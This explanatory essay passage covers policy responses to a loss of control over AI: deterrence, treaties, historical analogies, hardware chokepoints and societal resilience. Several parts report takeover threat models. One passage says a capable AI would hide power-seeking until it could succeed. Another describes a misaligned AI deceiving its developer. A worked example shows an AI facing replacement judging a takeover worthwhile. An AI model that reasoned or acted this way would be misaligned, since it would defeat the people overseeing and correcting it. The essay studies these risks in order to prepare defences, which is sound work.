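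The main objection is that nobody would know when to strike. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is easy to see and hard to mistake, but AI progress happens inside buildings that look the same from outside whether the work is going well or badly. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* says a country could miss an advance that let its rival achieve dominance, or mistake normal activity for a threat and attack.

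*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was an early critique of the proposal. The political scientist Michael Mazarr has since restated its objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. The threat might also encourage a race, because a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the strike. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, in what the three critics called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

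Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They think capable countries would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so it is worth looking for measures that keep those threats from escalating. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes governments would otherwise leave each other's projects alone, but it leaves open how a government would recognise when to act.

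Sabotage can stop a project in a known building, but it is much less useful once copies of an escaped AI are running on thousands of other people's machines. Regular sabotage would also make it harder to tell who was behind an incident. If American and Chinese agencies regularly interfered with each other's training runs, engineers who found strange behaviour in a data centre would suspect a foreign attack first. The Robot Insurgency participants found it hard to tell China from a rogue AI even without a history of such sabotage.

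### Promising not to attack

Mazarr proposes that the two governments instead promise not to attack each other's AI projects. This is part of a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States would also gather much better intelligence on AI progress and accidents abroad, keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its infrastructure and society able to withstand AI-related attacks. He considers this resilience the most important part, since a government that expects to survive an attack has less reason to strike first.

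The strategy relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that neither side suddenly gains total superiority. OpenAI's agents had mixed results on research tasks, which is consistent with uneven progress. Gradual progress is less certain, given how quickly models beat the cyber test that AISI expected to last. Mazarr accepts that leaders might act rashly if they believed a sudden change was coming, and that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

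Both governments would also keep developing AI as fast as before. In the terms of RAND's model, the strategy reduces the chance that fear of losing starts a war but does little to persuade anyone to choose the careful pace. Only each country's own safety work would reduce the risk of losing control.

Some of Mazarr's measures could make an escaped AI harder to stop. To protect American AI from attack, he suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of it and adding redundancy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly propose making the AI industry more resilient to deter conflict. These are almost the same properties that make a system hard to shut down. If an AI took over hidden data centres, foreign governments that wanted to help could not find them, and local police and power companies might not know where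 they were either. Making hospitals, water and food supplies more resilient does not have this drawback, because it helps a country survive both a foreign attack and a shutdown it carries out itself.

### A treaty with inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to stop the race altogether. Its draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would create a coalition under an executive council that starts with only the United States and China. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a proven record of solving alignment problems.

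The treaty would limit AI mainly by the total number of calculations used to train it:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a trillion trillion. Some existing models exceed this. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as many and gpt-oss-120b about five times.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.
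- Governments would ban research that made general AI more capable or undermined the inspections. They would check by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence.

The research ban is the part most likely to alarm scientists, and Scher and colleagues say they do not like it either. They include it because better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability, by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations to train today could be trained with fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and would then need no approval. Without the ban, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers.

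A country that broke the treaty's rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, coalition members could disrupt its project by other means, including sabotage. Inspectors would know far more about the project before anyone resorted to sabotage than rival governments would without a treaty.

The British government has argued that a country acting alone would achieve little, and the institute's estimates support this. If the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

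Scher and colleagues admit that neither government wants such a treaty, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as measures to build confidence and transparency. They also accept that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets and that governments could abuse the powers the treaty gives them. In RAND's terms, the treaty would supply the verification that makes restraint possible when both governments fear the shared damage enough, but it can't create that fear by itself.

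The treaty could also come too late if it takes several years to negotiate, even though AI research is still well short of full automation. Its designers wanted it in place before AI could do much of that research, because controls would otherwise have to cover how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

Even a much weaker agreement would be useful in an emergency. The Robot Insurgency participants had no list of systems to shut down and no established channel to Beijing. A register of large data centres and a small group of American and Chinese officials who already knew each other would help with both, even if neither country had slowed its research.

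### What governments did about the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that rival countries can restrain a profitable technology. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

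Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole. As the evidence improved, they tightened it to require a full phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the world has stopped using about 99% of the chemicals that the treaty covers.

Governments and companies had several reasons to accept limits on CFCs. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed outside, which made staying out costly. Poorer countries received extra time and, from 1990, money to help them switch. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed regulation for years but began to support international limits in 1986 because it expected to be able to sell substitutes. American officials had calculated that cutting CFCs would bring the United States benefits worth many times the cost even if no other country followed, so in the terms of RAND's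 model, the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

AI resembles CFCs in some ways. A few companies build the leading models, and one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the advanced chips they need, so a coalition that controlled the chip trade could put real pressure on outsiders. The possible harm would also affect every country. But a government could expect a decisive strategic advantage from AI, which none expected from CFCs. A company that had to give up its most capable AI would also have no equal substitute to sell, whereas companies that gave up CFCs could switch to other coolants.

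Violations were also easier to detect with CFCs. In 2018 scientists noticed that the amount of one banned CFC in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They traced much of the extra gas to eastern China, the authorities there cracked down, and emissions soon dropped again. Secret AI training leaves nothing in the atmosphere for another country to measure, so inspectors would need power records, chip registers or access to the data center.

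The biggest difference is that governments had 13 years between the first warning and the treaty, and a few months' delay in the negotiations would not have mattered much.

### What governments did about COVID-19

Governments had weeks to act together against COVID-19. International rules already required a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of identifying a potential international health emergency. Chinese laboratories decoded the virus's genome in the first days of January 2020, but it was not made public until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai published it without official permission. The authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day. The WHO could not send inspectors without China's consent, and its joint mission with Chinese experts began only on 16 February.

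The WHO declared an international emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, its highest level of alarm at the time. Many governments then did little for weeks, and an independent panel later called February "a lost month". When the danger became obvious, countries competed for supplies. By late April, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of masks and other medical goods. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and President Trump called it the "Chinese virus". The UN Security Council did not pass a resolution on the pandemic until July, largely because the United States and China could not agree on whether to mention the WHO.

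An AI incident could easily repeat this. The country where it began would have reasons to hide it, as Chinese officials did with the virus, and an American company or agency might be just as reluctant to admit that its model had escaped. The incident would cross borders quickly and get worse while governments argued. They might never agree on the cause, as they still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. The pandemic also shows that a large shared danger does not guarantee cooperation. All countries would have gained from ending it sooner, but they still competed for scarce masks to protect their own nurses.

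Yet by early April 2020, governments had put about half the world's people under some form of lockdown, although no treaty required it. They watched one another and copied what seemed to work. Other countries might likewise shut down infected data centres if they saw that it helped the first few.

This kind of parallel action would probably work less well against a rogue AI. A lockdown protected the country that imposed it, whatever its neighbours did. Closing American data centres would do little to stop copies of the AI in countries that kept theirs open, and those copies could attack American networks from abroad. However, a very capable AI needs specialised hardware, which is concentrated in fewer places than the people a virus infects, so the governments that control most of that hardware would not need every other country to act with them.

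The fastest successes of the pandemic came from work that scientists had done before it. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after the virus's genome was published, because it and the US National Institutes of Health had already worked on a vaccine for a related coronavirus. For AI, the equivalent preparation would include shared technical methods for identifying who each AI agent belongs to, and a tested communication line between Washington and Beijing. Neither requires the United States and China to agree first on who should win the AI race.

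## Why do some hold that a decisive response remains possible?

A late and clumsy response to AI could still succeed if the AI continued to depend on things that people control, so optimists can accept that governments are slow and that rivals distrust each other. Governments lost weeks at the start of COVID-19, and OpenAI took 17 days to stop a model running on its own computers, but both eventually acted. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, expect slow adoption to give people time. Other optimists put their hopes in hardware, public alarm, AI that works for the defenders, or a society that can survive more damage.

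### Hardware that is hard to hide

AI software can spread across the world in seconds, but very few factories can make the chips that run it. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on the most advanced chips, and it sold 44 of them in 2024. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make most of the world's leading AI chips, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the fast memory those chips need. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, said in October 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell processors in four quarters.

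The largest data centres are easy to find. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that a typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and that the largest ones under construction would use 20 times as much. OpenAI and its partners planned about 1.2 gigawatts for their site in Abilene, Texas, which is more than most nuclear reactors produce. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of such sites from building permits and satellite photographs of their cooling equipment. In its 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters, the United States had about three quarters of the computing power and China about 15%. The survey covered at most a fifth of the world's total, but if those shares are roughly right worldwide, two governments could reach most of the hardware.

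These sites also need people. Meta reported that while it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all the restarts, but it could not replace a broken chip. Until robots can do that work, an AI that drove away its technicians would slowly lose its hardware.

Governments already ask large electricity users what they are doing. In the European Union, operators of data centres above 500 kilowatts must report their energy use every year. Quebec's electricity company has a separate category for cryptocurrency mining above 50 kilowatts, and can charge customers differently if they misdescribed what their computers were for. Neither rule concerns AI safety, but officials could use a similar one to learn, before an emergency, which sites run the most capable models and what else would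 stop if they shut those sites down.

The best objection is that running a model takes far less hardware than training one. DeepSeek trained the model underlying its R1 system on 2,048 Nvidia chips, but a single server with eight newer chips can run R1. That server draws about 10 kilowatts, a fiftieth of the European reporting threshold and a fifth of Quebec's. It would also fall below the 16-chip limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. A rogue AI that got hold of one in every 10,000 of Nvidia's six million Blackwell processors would have 600, enough for 75 such servers.

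Closing the big data centres might therefore leave an escaped AI running, but it would greatly limit what the AI could do. Seventy-five servers are plenty for breaking into companies, but far too few to do the work of millions of people or to run the large experiments that would make the AI much more capable. Defenders who kept control of the large sites would have thousands of times as much computing power as the AI. This advantage would shrink as models became more efficient, and it depends on the AI having escaped before anyone put it in charge of the large sites.

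### Politics after a scare

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming incident that is small enough to survive and clear enough to prompt action. Drug regulation in the United States shows how much a warning shot can change. Senator Estes Kefauver had been struggling to pass a bill on the drug industry when news broke that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In October 1962, less than a year after the German manufacturer withdrew the drug, Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove their medicines worked.

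Something similar may have begun with AI. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The break-in may not have prompted the letter, since collecting that many signatures takes time, but many of the signatories would have to carry out the slowdown themselves.

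Their employers soon joined them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he outlined a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

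The proposed 60-day wait would barely have covered the time between OpenAI's first warning sign in May and the start of its shutdown in July. It could still matter, because it would give staff longer to understand what a new model does before that model speeds up the development of its successor.

Voters are also worried. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reports that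 the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favouring safety did well. It says strong legislation has become much more likely.

But public concern does not always lead to action. After a gunman killed 20 children at an American primary school in 2012, polls found that around 90% of Americans supported background checks for more gun buyers. A bill to require them failed in the Senate four months later. Efforts to regulate AI could easily fail in the same way. Transformer found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and any new law will need President Trump's signature unless two-thirds of both houses override him. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The bills that would let officials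 order a shutdown have not passed.

A capable system may also give no warning. If it understands that a failed attempt to gain power would lead to a crackdown, it has good reason to wait until it expects to succeed. Most incidents people see would then come from systems too weak or too careless to wait, and a year without incidents would be poor evidence of safety.

This second objection is strong if one model is suddenly much more capable than all the others. It is weaker if AI improves in steps, because every system that wanted power, even the less capable ones, would have to hide it, and one mistake could expose the problem. Several companies' agents have already been caught misbehaving. A larger incident could well come before AI is able to win, but a decisive response would still require politicians to treat it as a warning about later systems and not just as a fault in one product.

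### Defenders get better tools too

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published "AI 2027", a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. In its darker ending, an AI that dominates the world releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published a reply in July 2025. Kokotajlo (2025) reprinted it in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and added his own objections.

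Buterin's main objection is that the scenario gives the attacker almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. The same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If medicine advances that quickly, he argues, people should also be much better at stopping a plague.

He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease to a quarter. Tests that detect infections within hours could cut it to a third of what remained, and even a crude boost to the immune system could reduce it by another third. Together these would reduce spread 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to 0.83, and an outbreak dies out when each case causes, on average, less than one new case.

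Stopping measles would take all three measures. Without the immune boost, each case would still cause 1.25 others, so the disease would keep spreading. Cleaner air alone would be enough to stop the original strain of COVID-19, where each case caused about three others. An engineered disease could be worse than either. The measures also don't address killer drones the size of mosquitoes or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. Buterin sets both threats aside and thinks people could defend themselves against them in other ways.

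Buterin expects computer security to favour defenders in the end as well. If only attackers have an AI that is superb at finding software flaws, they will find many. If software makers have one too, they can run it on every program before release and fix what it finds. He expects flaws to survive in less important software and where it is unclear what people wanted a program to do, but thinks the software that guards essential systems could become very secure.

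Software makers released fixes at a record rate in 2026, as one would expect early in this process. But GPT-6.2 Astra still took over AISI's hardest test network, so the process is not complete. Even if defenders would eventually have the advantage, they could lose during the years it takes to replace old software.

Buterin wants people to defend themselves against manipulation with AI that runs on their own devices and works for them. A few programs that check messages for scams already do this. Giving everyone a capable AI of this kind would be difficult, but he thinks it might be enough to equip the officials, programmers and executives who make the most important decisions. They would then have an independent adviser slightly less intelligent than the AI trying to persuade them.

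Buterin does not expect people to win such a conflict cleanly. He hopes, more modestly, that an AI already in a powerful position would not risk an attack that might partly fail. This requires that the AI does not already control local police and other physical defences everywhere, cannot hack all of them at once, and has not persuaded everyone that defence is unnecessary. He therefore sees danger in letting one company or country get far ahead, even if it means well. He would spread AI more widely, including through open-weight models, but still favours slowing down, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

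Kokotajlo asks who would build all this. In the scenario, the leading AI has deceived the company that made it and the US government, and its rivals are either also misaligned or too far behind. The AI could run impressive defence projects while quietly neglecting the ones that would stop it, and nobody would agree that this was suspicious. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one had trustworthy AI. He doubts this will happen, because making AI trustworthy would probably delay a company by more than three months.

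Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, said that a six-month lead might not matter much if it takes years to build the factories and robots needed for a takeover. Human experts could also list promising defences themselves and see whether the AI had missed the best ones. But this check would work only while people could still judge the ideas, and Davidson doubted that the company would make the effort.

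The two men differ mainly over how many independent AI systems there will be. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the same discussion that even several might not be enough, since misaligned systems could combine against people and divide the gains. Davidson replied that one of them might instead betray the others to humans in return for a promised reward. People could use courts to make that promise more believable than one between AIs plotting to break the law.

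Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection applies even if the technology works. Some people have developed delusions that long conversations with chatbots seemed to feed, and Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of it. He added that even COVID-19 had not led to massive investment in defences against the next disaster. This objection is probably Buterin's most serious problem in the near term, because governments could make air cleaner without superintelligence and have still done little about it.

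### From impossible to extremely costly

Yudkowsky and others expect that people could not manage a loss of control to a superintelligence. Gruetzemacher thinks people can change that by altering the world in advance so that fewer situations are beyond recovery. He proposes that experts assume an AI has already escaped, list everything that would have to remain true for people to regain control, and then look for ways to guarantee each condition.

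One item on his list is that people can shut down each large power station by hand, using controls that no hacker can bypass. Restarting a station would require two people to be physically present. Even an AI that had taken over every computer in the station could not keep it running if people wanted to shut it down. The AI would have to persuade or threaten them, which is much less certain to work than exploiting a software flaw.

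Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of persuading any one guard and needs to persuade three at each of 40 power stations. If the guards decide independently, it has a 2.7% chance at each station and could expect to succeed at about one. Any guard who refused could raise the alarm. But the guards may not decide independently, since a convincing forged order from the head of the power company could fool all three at a station at once, and perhaps those at all 40 stations.

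Gruetzemacher would also monitor equipment for making dangerous organisms, since many accounts of an AI takeover rely on an engineered disease. The monitoring would help against terrorists too, though he expects regulating this equipment to be politically harder than changing the controls on a power station.

Another kind of resilience would reduce the harm from people's own countermeasures. Gruetzemacher starts with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their findings. Medicines and electricity also need attention. In the shutdown model, officials had to be completely sure of the danger before turning off essential services at a cost of $600 billion. If food reserves and backup power halved that cost, they would need to be only 50% sure. The more drastic classes of containment would then become realistic.

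Gruetzemacher hopes that this would also deter an AI from trying to take over, since it would face more obstacles and a more believable threat of shutdown. How well this works depends on what the AI has to lose. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and continued cooperation at 50. It should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 50%. If its developer is about to replace it and cooperation is worth only 2, a 3% chance is enough. Gruetzemacher accepts that systems expecting replacement may take significant risks. Companies now replace their leading models every few months. Deterrence also would not prevent an accidental loss of control.

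The best objection is that hardening may fail against an adversary far more capable than its designers. Humans have already beaten some strong defences. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm, which researchers widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a portable drive. A superintelligence might also use a method that no expert had anticipated, just as nobody fortifying a city in 1930 could have planned for an atomic bomb. Gruetzemacher wants defences to rest on physical and mathematical limits that no AI can escape, but some of these limits are less certain than others. Most everyday encryption, for example, relies on problems that nobody has proved to be hard.

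This is a good reason to doubt any promise that people could always regain control, but a weaker reason to leave the defences as they are. The agent in the leased-server example was far short of superintelligence, and manual controls would have made it much less dangerous. Gruetzemacher can also fairly say that this work could start now, without anyone solving alignment or agreeing to slow down. Finishing it would be harder, because many of the measures would need to apply worldwide.

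### Endurance as an advantage

Governments racing to build AGI may not spend money on surviving it. In two proposals, RAND tries to show that this spending would serve their interests.

Frelinger and Mueller call their strategy AGI Rideout. In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack is to survive it and still be able to respond. During the Cold War, both superpowers put missiles on submarines partly for this reason, so neither had to fire first for fear of losing its weapons. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter rivals' fast-changing AI weapons. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster however AGI arrives and to leave later leaders as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

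A government that expected to survive coming second in the AI race would have less reason to neglect safety or attack the leader, so the strategy could make a joint response to a rogue AI easier. But it would do little to stop a rogue AI directly, and like Mazarr's plan, it has the drawback that a hardened AI industry is harder to shut down.

Jackson (2026) makes a more commercial case in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He expects "normal AI accidents", a phrase adapted from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct a mistake. AI agents act quickly and often work inside such systems. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, nearly a quarter of firms already using AI said they used agents at least moderately, but only a fifth had a mature way of governing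 them.

Jackson argues that the race to develop advanced AI is short, but that the benefits of AI arrive over many years and accidents reduce them. A country that starts late can therefore overtake one that started early if it loses less to accidents.

For example, suppose advanced AI is worth 100 a year to any country that has it. The first country to get it loses 40 a year to accidents and keeps 60. The second gets it three years later but is better prepared, so it loses only 10 a year and keeps 90. The first country is 180 ahead when the second one starts. The second closes the gap by 30 a year and catches up after six years.

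This argument is a useful answer to the worry that competition will make companies drop their fallbacks, because it gives companies a selfish reason to keep them. But it works only if the careful company gets most of the benefit. Jackson compares AI accidents to fires, which can start on one person's land and burn down the neighbours' houses. A firm that pays for good precautions could still lose heavily because another firm did not. His argument also concerns accidents that cost millions or billions of dollars, well short of a global catastrophe, and it holds only if companies can recover from every accident.

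### Why worried experts and sceptics disagreed

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Eleven participants were worried experts. The 11 sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Over eight weeks the participants debated online and in moderated calls, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

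They hardly moved. The worried group's median estimate that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason. They were much closer on some other questions:

| Median forecast | Worried experts | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
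| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI causes extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

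Rosenberg and colleagues name expected societal response as one of four key drivers of the disagreement. The others are how soon AI will far exceed people in every relevant field, how often AI will develop goals that might lead to extinction, and how hard it will remain to kill everyone. They did not measure how much each contributed.

The sceptics generally expected people to notice trouble and deal with it. One compared humanity to an immune system, which reacts to a small infection before it becomes a large one. In one call, a moderator from the institute argued similarly that governments would clamp down after a warning shot, because regulators had slowed self-driving cars. The worried experts replied that efforts to limit nuclear weapons and climate change had fallen short, that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that companies have strong incentives to take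 risks.

Some of the worried experts became more hopeful when they saw a response. Six lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI after GPT-4's release. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. All 11 also said they would lower their estimates if governments adopted a particular set of AI regulations by 2030.

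In a quick exercise about warning shots, eight worried experts considered two AI incidents before 2030, the second deadlier than the first. Six said this would make them more worried, because it would show that AI was dangerous. But when seven of the group answered a fuller version of the question, four said it would make them less worried. The numbers are tiny, but the answers fit both sides of the argument about warning shots, since a disaster is evidence of danger and may also prompt people to act.

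The strongest shared test was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. The sceptics put the chance at 1% and the worried experts at 25%. In one typical pair, learning the answer would have closed only about 5% of the gap on average. The Hugging Face break-in does not settle the question, because the agents do not appear to have copied themselves.

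The group was small, and the organisers chose its members because they disagreed, so the medians are weak evidence of what experts in general think. The forecasts were also made more than three years before AI agents broke into other companies. They still show that optimism about society's response can depend on other people's pessimism. One sceptic said that his low estimate came partly from safety researchers' high estimates, because people who expect a disaster work harder to prevent it. He called this a "warning paradox" and wondered whether it was wise to have more confidence in the researchers than they had in themselves.
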